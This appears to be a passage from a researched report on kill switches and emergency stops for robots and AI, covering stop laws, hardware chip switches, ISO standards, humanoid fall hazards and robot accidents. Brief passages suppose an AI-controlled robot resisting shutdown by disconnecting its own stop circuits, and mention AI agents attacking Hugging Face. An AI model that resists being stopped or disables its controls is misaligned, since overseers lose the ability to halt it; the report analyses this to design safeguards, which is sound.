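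The emotional switch would do little to stop a physically dangerous robot. The draft is one of nine planned mandatory standards for humanoids, and rules on stopping the whole machine would fit better in the standards on mechanical safety or managing the whole robot. The draft does show that an "off switch" can disable some functions, such as flattering the owner, and leave others working, such as helping her out of bed.

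### What the law can require of a machine

Perez thinks the term "kill switch" makes stopping a machine sound simpler than it is. Besides someone building a way to stop the machine, the law has to settle who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. An escalator is an easy case, because anyone can see the danger and press the button. Yet when a man fell and became trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

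The law also cannot require what is physically impossible. No rule can make a train stop instantly, but a speed limit can keep its stopping distance short enough. A heavy mechanical arm cannot stop instantly either, so a regulator might have to limit its speed near people. Perez applies this reasoning to machines that might resist being stopped. If nobody can rely on the machine's cooperation, the law has to restrict the machine's abilities beforehand and require controls outside it.

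Only seven of the forty texts that Perez surveyed contain a binding requirement to stop something. Just three of those (the EU AI Act, the older Korean law and Vietnam's law) provide a way to stop a system while it is running. Most of the rest are about suspending a service or ending its use.

He also examined 1,213 reports of harm from the public AI Incident Database. In about 80 per cent of them, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from technical devices built to stop the system on the spot. Companies, courts and public agencies were responsible for the others, including the 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after faulty flight-control software contributed to two crashes.

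These figures do not show how often kill switches fail. The database collects things that went wrong, so a switch that worked without attracting notice would seldom appear in it. Two language models did most of the classification, and when Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed, he changed the classification of five.

The results for physical harm are more relevant to robots. In 64 of these cases, a stop would have been possible but was missing. 51 of them lacked the technology, and the other 13 lacked the legal authority to use it. One example is a security robot that ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016 and then continued its patrol. Only nine of the 51 cases involved robots, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that giving officials the power to stop dangerous robots would not be enough unless someone also built a working switch.

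Perez found only two cases in which he judged that a system had resisted being stopped. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022, which is very different from a robot deliberately working against its owner.

He proposes several duties for machines that AI agents control:

- The maker would fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone nearby could use, without a password or technical knowledge.
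- The agent could not decide for itself whether to obey a valid stop command, and could not disable the mechanism that carries it out.
- Every company that controls part of the system would keep its own means of stopping that part. Stopping a model in a data centre may not cancel an instruction that it has already sent.
- For some actions that cannot be undone, the law would require a delay during which a person could step in.

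Perez also wants systems to check that a stop command comes from someone authorized to give it, so that an impostor can't use it. That is hard to combine with a button that anyone can press. An impostor would have to be near the robot to press its button, whereas a remote command could come from anywhere, but a burglar could still use the button to disable a robot guarding a house. The delay could not help much against a physical attack either, because a robot that waited before every movement would be useless.

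### The dispute over switches in chips

Kaku wants to put the switch in a chip, and some American lawmakers have considered something similar to prevent the smuggling of AI chips. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill would require tracking technology and could later allow remote kill switches. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips already contained a secret means of access.

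Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied to both in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that Nvidia's chips have no such features and never should. Reber argues that a switch built into the hardware is a permanent weakness that the owner cannot remove, and that a hacker who learns to operate it gains the same power as the government. The damage could be severe because the chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. He contrasts a hardware switch with the feature for remotely wiping a lost phone, which is optional software that the owner controls.

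Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the American government introduced in 1993. It encrypted messages but let the government obtain the keys, and researchers found serious flaws in it. The comparison is imperfect, since a kill switch need not let anyone read anything. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because foreign customers might not buy chips that the American government could turn off, though this does not make Reber's security argument wrong.

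Supporters of hardware controls have a design that partly addresses Reber's point. In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed "operating licenses" for chips. A security module in the chip would let it work only while it had a valid licence key, which someone would have to renew periodically. In April 2025 James Petrie and Aarne described a version in which the manufacturer or a regulator would give permission. Both proposals were published before Reber's post.

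The designers of a chip licence could publish how it works and let buyers check that it does nothing else, which would answer the complaint about hidden backdoors. The chip stops when its licence expires, so it does not need to accept a remote shutdown command. But an attacker could still steal the keys or block renewals, and the issuer could disable a great many chips by withholding licences. Perez likes that the machine stops unless someone acts, but he notes that the safeguard then depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence.

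A licence would be a crude safeguard for a robot. If the licence lasted a month, a robot that became dangerous on the second day could keep operating for four more weeks. A harmless robot might stop in the middle of a job because its owner had lost the internet connection and couldn't renew the licence.

Kaku's chip could avoid some of Nvidia's objections if it had no outside connection and responded only to what happened inside the robot. A hacker in another country could not then trigger it. But the manufacturer could not fix a mistake in it remotely, and someone who knew what triggered it might still find a way to set it off.

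### Why almost nobody requires an automatic switch

A person has to decide to use any of the switches in the table. The AI Act's preamble comes a little closer to Kaku's idea, calling for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A fixed limit on a robot's speed would be such a constraint, though it would apply all the time and would not need to detect a murderous thought.

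The PAUSE Act of 2026, a Californian bill about chatbots that did not become law, came closest to legally requiring an automatic switch. If a user of a companion chatbot gave two credible signs of being in crisis within 72 hours, the company would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. Software would probably have had to detect those signs, but it would have checked for danger in the user's messages rather than in the chatbot's intentions.

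Human control has the advantage that inspectors can test it by pressing a stop button and seeing whether the machine halts. To test Kaku's chip, they would need an agreed description of a murderous thought and a safe way to produce one in a robot.

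## Emergency stops in robots at work today

Industrial robots have had stop buttons for decades, and international standards specify how the buttons must work and how reliable they must be. Cutting the power works well for a machine that is harmless once it is off, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, and manufacturers are still working out an alternative.

### From the button to the brakes

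On a typical robot arm, an emergency stop works like this:

1. The button pushes apart two pairs of electrical contacts, each in its own circuit. Current flows through both circuits as long as all is well, so a cut wire has the same effect as a press.
2. A safety relay, a small device that only watches these circuits, switches off as soon as either circuit loses its current.
3. The relay opens two contactors, which are heavy switches placed one after the other on the motors' power supply. Either of them can cut the power by itself if the other has welded shut.
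4. The motors lose power and the brakes clamp the joints. Springs press the brakes on, and electromagnets hold them off only while current flows, so the brakes need no power to work.
5. The button stays down until someone releases it, usually with a twist. The robot then needs a separate start command before it moves again.

The buttons must also have positive opening, as Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* states. This means the force of the hand pressing the button directly separates the contacts, even if they have stuck together.

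A second circuit adds little protection if the first can fail unnoticed. Motor Control Warehouse, a British supplier, says the best relays therefore check both themselves and the contactors. If one contactor has welded shut, the relay blocks the next start, and a technician can replace that contactor while the other still works.

The stop signal bypasses the robot's main computer, which plans its movements, because that computer may be what has gone wrong. A program that has frozen or is swinging the arm towards a worker may not carry out a command to stop. The main computer's software is also too large, and changes too often, for anyone to check every case. A relay has so few parts that an engineer can work out what happens when each one breaks. Many newer robots replace the relay with a safety PLC (programmable logic controller), a small industrial computer that runs only a short program.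 Schneider Electric tells its customers to have that program check the button in every cycle and give the stop command priority over all others.

This design can handle the kind of fault in Kaku's imagined drone, which keeps shooting because of a short circuit. Someone would still have to notice the fault and reach the button.

### What ISO 13850 and ISO 10218 require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main rules for emergency stops. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), or ISO 13850, covers almost all machines except hand-held ones and those on which a stop would not reduce the risk. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must always be available and override everything else the machine is doing. The stop may not disable other protective functions, such as one that releases a trapped person.

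Two of the requirements are hard for walking robots to meet. The stop must not create additional hazards, and nobody should have to consider its effects before pressing the button. The second rule makes sense because a frightened person has no time to think about what the machine will do next.

The standard also forbids designers from using an emergency stop in place of fences and other safeguards. Bumpus and O’Donovan, two safety consultants, call the emergency stop the last line of defence.

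Engineers divide stops into three categories, which the sensor maker Leuze summarises from the standard on electrical equipment:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine slows to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

Only categories 0 and 1 can serve as an emergency stop. Category 1 is often better for a heavy arm because the motors can help slow it down. Category 2 suits a robot waiting for a worker to load the next part, but it leaves the motors powered, so a fault in their controls could set the robot moving again.

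ISO 10218 applies these ideas to industrial robots. The 2011 edition required much the same reliability of every safety function, but the February 2025 edition sets a default for each one. Matthias Umbreit, who works on ISO's robotics committee, explains the changes in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A designer can depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. Very weak robots, which can hardly hurt anyone, are now a separate class with easier requirements.

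Besides the emergency stop, every robot application must have a protective stop, which triggers automatically when, for example, someone opens a gate or steps through a light beam. The application must also have a reduced speed of no more than 250 millimetres a second. The new edition adds a "normal stop" for the end of a shift, which must halt the robot without letting it drop its load. Umbreit writes that this should also discourage workers from using the emergency stop for everyday purposes.

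The protective stop is an automatic switch, so factories already have something similar to Kaku's chip. It responds to a person's position and needs no information about the robot's intentions. By default, it must also be more reliable than the emergency stop, probably because it is triggered many times a day and people depend on it whenever they go near the robot.

### How often the stop itself fails

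Functional safety is the engineering discipline that sets and checks how reliably a safety device must work. Its standard for machine controls defines five performance levels, from a to e. Each level is a range for the average number of dangerous failures per hour, meaning those that leave the device unable to do its job. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the safety controller in Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot, reaches level d.

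The hourly rates are so small that they are easier to understand across a large number of robots. If 10,000 robots each run for 2,000 hours a year, roughly one working shift a day, together they run for 20 million hours. The last column shows each hourly rate multiplied by that total.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year among 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 200 to 2,000 |
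| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 60 to 200 |
| c (default for the emergency stop) | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 to 60 |
| d (default for the protective stop) | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 20 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.2 to 2 |

So at level d, between 2 and 20 of the 10,000 robots would lose the safety function each year. If each robot worked 20 hours a day, as the newest Digit is meant to, it would run for 7,300 hours a year, and between 7 and 73 robots would lose the function annually.

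A failed emergency stop hurts someone only if an emergency happens before anyone finds the fault. Suppose that workers test every button once a month and that each robot has one real emergency a year. A fault then goes unnoticed for about 83 working hours on average. At the worse end of level d, the chance that the button doesn't work in a given emergency is about 1 in 12,000, so the 10,000 robots would have a little under one such case a year. At the better end, they would have one every twelve years. Testing only once a year would make these cases twelve times as common, so monthly testing reduces the risk by about as much as moving up a whole performance level.

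Engineers calculate these rates from the known failure rates of the parts and the layout of the circuit, because a new robot has too few operating hours to confirm them. Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, has logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if its safety functions had never failed in that time, a statistician could say with 95 per cent confidence only that they fail less than once in about 22,000 hours. Showing that they fail less than once in a million hours would take about 3 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 robots could log that many hours in two months, but buyers of the first few hundred have to rely on the calculated rates.

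### Whether the robot stops in time

A stop that works perfectly is useless if the person reaches the robot before it has come to rest. ISO 13855 tells designers how far from the danger to put a light beam or other sensor. The formula in the 2024 edition, as Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives it, is:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the separation distance in millimetres. K is the speed at which a person approaches, 2,000 millimetres a second for a reaching arm or 1,600 for walking. T is the time from when the sensor detects someone until the machine has stopped. DDS allows for how far a person can reach past the sensor before it reacts, and Z allows for things such as measurement error and worn brakes.

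A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops a robot when something interrupts it. If the sensor and safety controller take 0.1 seconds to respond, the robot takes 0.4 seconds to stop, DDS is 100 millimetres and Z is 50, the distance based on the speed of a person's reaching arm is 2,000 × 0.5 + 150, or 1,150 millimetres. Because this is over 500 millimetres, the standard lets designers repeat the calculation with walking speed, as long as the result is at least 500. That gives 1,600 × 0.5 + 150, so the light curtain must stand at least 950 millimetres from the danger.

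Most of that distance comes from the time the arm takes to stop. The light curtain in Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* responds in 0.0069 seconds, during which a walking person covers about 11 millimetres, so a faster sensor would hardly reduce the distance. Lighter arms, lower speeds and stronger brakes reduce it more.

An emergency stop can only be a back-up, because people take time to press it. If a bystander takes two seconds to notice the danger and hit the button, a walking person covers 3.2 metres in that time, and even a robot arm limited to 250 millimetres a second moves half a metre.

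The 2024 edition adds a term for a moving danger, such as a mobile robot. If the robot in the example were also rolling towards the person at one metre a second, it would travel 100 millimetres before its brakes came on and another 200 while it slowed down. The distance would rise to 1,250 millimetres.

These distances assume that people walk. The previous edition (ISO, 2010) excluded running and jumping from the calculation. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2024), does not cover the risk of something falling, which is a serious omission for robots with legs.

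### Why a walking robot breaks the scheme

A robot arm is in a safe state once it has lost power and clamped its brakes. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its hips, knees and ankles. If its power is cut mid-step, it falls, and locking its joints would only keep its body rigid as it fell.

Michele Silva of Reynolds & Moore, a functional safety firm, warned in a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". The article, republished by Mint, put the heaviest models near 200 pounds, or about 90 kilograms. Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If a rigid pole of that height toppled over, its top would hit the ground at about 7 metres a second, nearly thirty times the reduced speed that ISO 10218 allows for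 a robot arm. A jointed robot would not fall exactly like a pole, but even a much slower fall could injure someone badly.

None of the three stop categories solves the problem. Category 0 makes the robot fall immediately. Category 1 gives it time to crouch first, but its motors, sensors and balancing software must all work while it does. Category 2 leaves it standing, which requires the same parts to keep working. The emergency stop on a robot arm is trustworthy because it doesn't depend on any of these parts. If the balancing software has failed, the robot may fall under any of the three categories.

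A worker who sees a humanoid about to hit a colleague would have to consider whether cutting its power would make it fall on that colleague, although under ISO 13850 nobody should have to consider such effects. A cut wire, which safely stops a robot arm, could make a humanoid fall even when nothing else was wrong.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company's third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller separate from the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell over whenever the two had trouble communicating.

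### What makers have tried

Agility next moved the safety controller into the robot. Digit now has a safety PLC that can step in when the main computer has a software bug or makes a bad decision. It also has a category 1 stop, so it can come to a controlled halt before losing power or when communication fails. In announcing these features, Agility also listed a stop button on the robot and another on a wireless control panel. The company did not consider these features enough to protect people nearby, and it has kept every Digit at work behind barriers.

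Barriers around robots limit what they can do. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls. The company's Digit 5 robot is supposed to work without barriers. Its cameras and other sensors detect people, and the robot moves out of the way, stands still or sits down, depending on how close they are. A separate safety controller triggers these responses. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

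Digit 5 can lose power safely when it is sitting down. Infobae's *Así es el robot que se carga en 9 minutos* (2026) reports that the robot can stay seated with its motors off, which makes it safer to approach, and that it has pads to support it when it kneels. Its emergency stop button is on its back. That is a reasonable place if the danger is a fall or a collision, but someone the robot was attacking from the front would have trouble reaching it.

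The time the robot takes to sit down counts towards T in the distance formula. If sitting down takes two seconds, a walking person covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot has to detect people from further away than that. This would be difficult at the corner of a warehouse aisle, where someone may first come into view two metres away.

Neura Robotics, a German company, has designed its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1, to fall less dangerously. Its founder, David Reger, told the *Wall Street Journal* that if a knee stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. This would keep the fall within a small area and could help even when one joint has failed. But the working joints have to fold in the right order, so part of the control system must still work after the fault. Reger cited no independent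 test of the design.

The simplest way to keep a robot from falling during an emergency stop is to build it without legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the center of gravity low. A robot built this way stays upright when an ordinary emergency stop cuts its power. It can't climb stairs, but many warehouses have none where robots work.

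Agility and Nvidia both want Digit 5 to do more than stop or carry on. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, describes a range of responses that depend on the kind of human presence the robot detects, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. The robot uses an Nvidia computer and Nvidia's Halos safety software for this. Amit Goel, a senior director working on robotics at Nvidia, told the *Wall Street Journal* that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often.

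More communication between the main computer and the safety computer makes sense for a walking robot, because a safety computer that receives each leg's position can stop the robot at a better moment. But it also weakens the separation that made the old circuit trustworthy, since wrong information from the main computer could now cause the safety computer to make an error. Nobody outside the companies has yet shown which effect is larger. Nvidia says the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland is inspecting the system for "certification readiness", which comes before certification.

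Detecting people reliably is difficult. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says that the robot must first recognise that an approaching figure is a human and "not a stone pillar". A light curtain reacts to anything that blocks its beams, but a neural network might miss a person crouching behind a box, even if its electronics are working perfectly. Agility acknowledges the problem and is helping to write a separate ISO specification for AI in safety functions. The company wants makers to measure how often their models fail and to keep checking them once the robots are at work.

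### The missing standard for robots that can fall

No published ISO standard yet deals specifically with robots that have to balance. In a reader comment on The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), Akshay Chalana explains that the new edition of the standard can apply to a humanoid's arms but doesn't cover the hazards created when the robot moves around. Sárosi reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) and also concluded that the standards lag behind the technology.

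ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. According to its public summary, ISO's *Robotics*, the draft covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, and by mid-2026 the committee was reviewing a draft. ISO's member countries still have to vote on the draft, and ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028.

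The committee has no earlier rules on falling robots that it could adapt. In September 2025 a study group of the engineering association IEEE called for measures of a robot's stability, ways to test it and standards for how a robot should behave when it falls. Oitzman (2025) reported in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* that the group's leader, Aaron Prather, expected the resulting standards to take another 18 to 36 months. Oitzman concluded that companies would not be able to put humanoids to work safely among people until the standards were ready.

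Agility plans to put Digit 5 on general sale by the end of 2027, about half a year before ISO expects to publish the standard. The company is helping to write it, so it presumably knows roughly what the final version will require. But it will have to persuade its first customers with its own evidence and any outside assessments it can get.

The standard will apply only to workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It excludes household robots and robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A humanoid that helps an old person out of bed will therefore need other rules, though that person is much less able to get out of its way than a warehouse worker.

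### What a failure rate leaves out

A performance level describes how reliably a safety function responds when triggered, given that parts can wear out, break or stick. It doesn't cover whether the trigger is a good sign of danger, which is the harder problem for Kaku's chip. Suppose the chip had a level e circuit to cut the power but overlooked one murderous plan in ten. The circuit would almost never fail when triggered, but the robot could still carry out the plans the chip overlooked.

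Digit's designers avoid this problem by using a method that doesn't depend on what the robot intends. A robot that always stops or sits down when someone comes close can't punch that person, either through a software bug or out of malice. For a machine that moves boxes, this may be a better safeguard than a chip designed to read its thoughts. It wouldn't work for a robot nurse, which has to touch people, and it wouldn't stop a robot from hurting someone at a distance, for instance by starting a fire.

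The failure rates also assume that parts fail by chance. If two circuits each had an independent one in a thousand chance of being broken, both would be broken one time in a million. But a robot acting to keep itself running, with hands good enough to repair a machine, could disconnect both circuits, so the second would add almost no protection. ISO 10218 now includes some cybersecurity requirements that address intruders who tamper with a robot, but the performance level calculation does not account for an opponent of any kind.

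## Accidents, malfunctions and security failures

A robot can hurt someone even if its stop circuit works. The accidents that investigators and reporters have described in detail rarely involve a broken stop button. More often, nobody saw the danger, or the robot struck too quickly for anyone to react.

### Deaths in American workplaces

NIOSH, the American government's research institute for workplace safety, counted 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years (Layne, 2023, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*). In 32 of them, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. In 24, someone was doing maintenance on the robot at the time.

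Both the total and the number of maintenance cases are minimums. The national register of work deaths has no code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and would have missed deaths described in other terms. Many descriptions are also short, so some may leave out maintenance. It appears in 42 per cent of the cases before 2005 and 73 per cent of the later ones, but better record-keeping may account for much of that rise.

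The number of deaths hardly changed from one five-year period to the next, although factories around the world were installing about eight times as many robots a year in 2017 as in 1993, so the risk per robot probably fell. The figures don't include how many Americans worked near robots or for how long, so nobody can use them to calculate the death rate among these workers.

Layne did not record whether the robots had emergency stops or whether anyone pressed them. A stop button might not have saved the workers, given what they were doing. Of the seventeen descriptions that specify the maintenance task, twelve involve clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. It is tempting to do such a small job on a stationary robot without turning off the power. In one case, a driverless forklift started moving again and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

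For traditional industrial robots, Layne recommends keeping people out of the guarded area and using lockout during repairs. In a lockout, the worker cuts the power before going in and locks the switch off so that nobody else can restart the robot. The locked switch is also a kill switch, but workers use it before there is any danger. An emergency stop is a poor substitute, because a colleague who doesn't know someone is inside can release the button and restart the robot.

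Injuries are much more common than deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, nearly all in manufacturing.

An emergency stop can keep such an injury from getting worse. At Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, witnesses said a robot built to move aluminium parts pinned a software engineer and dug its metal claws into his back and arm. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) adds that someone had forgotten to switch off one of the three robots on the line, and that another worker had to press the emergency stop. The button worked, but only after the robot had injured the engineer and a colleague had noticed.

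### A man pinned in 1984

For *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (1986), NIOSH investigators Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin visited a factory where a hydraulic robot had killed an operator. The robot took metal castings out of a machine, cooled them in a tank and put them in a press. On 21 July 1984 the 34-year-old operator entered the robot's working area with an air hose, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor. As the robot turned, its rear end pinned him against a steel post that the company had installed for safety, to limit erratic movements of the arm.

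The robot already had a protective stop that was triggered by opening a gate in its safety rails. But there was an 81-centimetre gap beside the gate and a 48-centimetre gap at the far end of the rails, and a person could also climb over or through the rails. The operator got in without using the gate. Colleagues had seen him inside before while the robot was running and had warned him about it. Three weeks earlier, he had finished the manufacturer's training course, which taught operators not to do this.

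The robot stalled against his chest but kept pushing because its program was still commanding the movement. Nobody saw it happen. The operator of the next machine went to look only after hearing the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Other workers then tried several times to move the robot with its teach pendant, a hand-held control for programming it, but failed. Someone fetched a second pendant from the plant's other robot, and the director of manufacturing used it to free the man, who died five days later.

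The investigators did not mention an emergency stop in their account of the rescue. Pressing one at that point might not have freed him, since a robot can keep holding a trapped person after it stops. The rescuers needed to move the robot away from him. Sanderson and colleagues suggested programming robots to reverse when they hit something unexpected, and noted that one American manufacturer already had such a system.

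Kaku's chip would not have protected this man, because it is meant to detect murderous thoughts and the robot had none. A fence without gaps would have protected him better, and the company installed one after the accident.

The investigators called this the first publicly documented death of its kind in the United States, but Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm that fetched parts at a car plant struck and killed a worker. The arm kept working, and no one found the victim for half an hour. In both cases, an emergency stop was of little use without a second person close enough to see what was happening.

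### Humanoids in public

Most of the well-known accidents with humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026 happened while the robots were entertaining people. The mildest shows how long it can take to stop a robot, even with staff all around it.

In early 2026 a robot at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, danced too close to a table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. It kept going for another minute, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*. One employee could not pull it away, and two more had to help. The Daily Beast describes them fumbling with a remote control as they held on. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reports, from a two-minute video, that they eventually deactivated the robot and it froze mid-move.

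The robot was apparently working as designed. Haidilao said that staff had moved it closer to the table at a guest's request. An employee told The Mercury News that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*). Both explanations can be true, and neither involves a fault that an automatic switch inside the robot would necessarily have detected, unless it also monitored the position of nearby furniture.

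A robot can kick someone before anyone has time to disable it. On 12 November 2025, a humanoid at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, stepped forward during a show and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*. An employee was operating the robot by remote control but misjudged the distance, so having a person at the controls did not prevent the injury.

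On 1 June 2026, a robot performing at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang hit a boy in the stomach with a roundhouse kick. He was reportedly not seriously hurt (The Online Citizen, *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang*, 2026). Keeping people out of reach is the only effective protection against blows this fast. China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) reports that there was no solid barrier at this show or at the one where a robot kicked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth.

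A light cordon may not be enough to protect bystanders. On 21 March 2026, in Shaanxi province, a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree was spinning and kicking inside a cordoned-off area when its arm hit a boy in the face. Handlers then rushed in to restrain the robot, according to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026).

A manager at an amusement park told China Newsweek that his staff clear the crowd before any large movement and post a safety attendant beside the operator. But he said the industry has no common standard, so these precautions depend on each company's conscience. How quickly an operator can trigger an emergency stop often depends on experience. The magazine cites a forecast that China's robot rental market would grow tenfold in 2026, to 10 billion yuan. With that many more performances, accidents could become more frequent even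 if each show became safer.

Some accidents seem to come from the software that keeps a robot on its feet. During a test in China in 2025, a Unitree H1 thrashed about and knocked over the computer that controlled it. The robot stopped only when someone shut off all its power, according to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025). The summary attributes the malfunction to badly tuned balancing software. It also calls the incident an attack on an engineer, but an attempt to regain balance better fits that fault.

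In February 2026 one of Unitree's smaller G1 robots fell over in front of an audience and bloodied a man's face. *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, quotes a post on X claiming that the robot kicked him while trying to get up, because it was trained to do whatever it takes to stand. If so, such a robot is not safe after a fall until its motors are off.

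### What the makers knew

In mid-2026 humanoid makers said they knew of no one whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article in Mint. The girl in Xiangyang had lost her teeth about seven months earlier, which most people would call a serious injury. The makers may not have heard about it, because the press did not report it widely until August 2026. The museum's contractor later confirmed to China Newsweek that Unitree made the robot. The *Journal* article doesn't name Unitree among the companies it quotes.

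The delay also shows how incomplete the public record is. The family spent nine months trying to agree on compensation before the story spread, and settled soon afterwards, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). Accidents in laboratories and warehouses, where no audience is filming, may never become public. But a harmless stumble can get millions of views, so the number of viral videos is a poor guide to how dangerous humanoids are.

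So far, light robots have caused most of the injuries. The G1 weighs roughly 35 kilograms, while some newer humanoids weigh more than twice as much. A former engineer at the robot maker Figure AI alleged in a lawsuit that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. If true, this suggests that the same mistake could do much more damage with a stronger robot.

### When stopping is the danger

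Automatic stopping has been used more in driverless cars than in humanoids. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. The company said afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that some had first sent a request for confirmation to a remote worker. So many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind. Cars waiting in the road added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service.

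Each car was being cautious. One car waiting at a junction is only a nuisance, but a single event had affected all of them. Kaku's chip could have the same problem if every robot of a given model carried the same detector. One unfamiliar situation could then set off false alarms across a city, and the robots would stop wherever they were, including in doorways and on stairs.

A stopped vehicle may also be in the wrong place. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb and dragged her about six metres. It was programmed to pull over after a minor crash, which is a sensible response, but in this case staying put would have been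 much safer.

A general rule such as "stop" or "get out of the traffic" will sometimes be wrong, so a robot needs information about its surroundings to reach a safe state. Relying on that information makes the automatic switch more complicated and gives it more ways to go wrong.

### Access from outside

Security researchers have found remote connections in several commercial robots that could let outsiders take control of them. The Blaze's *Viral robot kung-fu kicks small child, drawing mom's ire* (2026) passes on an Axios report of such research on Unitree's robots. These findings don't show that anyone had used such a connection to injure a person.

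In 2024, hackers took over people's robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted insults through the loudspeakers. A humanoid robot with a similar security flaw could do much more harm than a vacuum cleaner.

A remote kill switch can make a robot less secure, as Nvidia has argued of kill switches in chips, and an intruder might also block the owner's command to stop. A hard-wired emergency stop avoids these problems, but to use it someone has to walk up to the robot while the intruder is controlling it.

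### Switching off one machine

A kill switch is also useless if nobody knows which machine to switch off. In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, too late for a kill switch to have stopped it.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), switching something off ends the danger only if people recognise the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and can interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A factory robot with a clearly marked stop button usually meets these conditions as long as somebody is watching. In the attack on Hugging Face, people did not recognise the danger in time. Switching off a robot while it is carrying a patient downstairs could create a greater hazard.

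It may be difficult to disable the right parts of a system in which many robots share one AI model in a data centre. A chip in one robot's body could stop that body, but the model might keep sending the same bad instructions to the others. Shutting down the data centre would stop the model and every robot that relies on it. Neither step would undo damage the robots had already caused, such as a fire.

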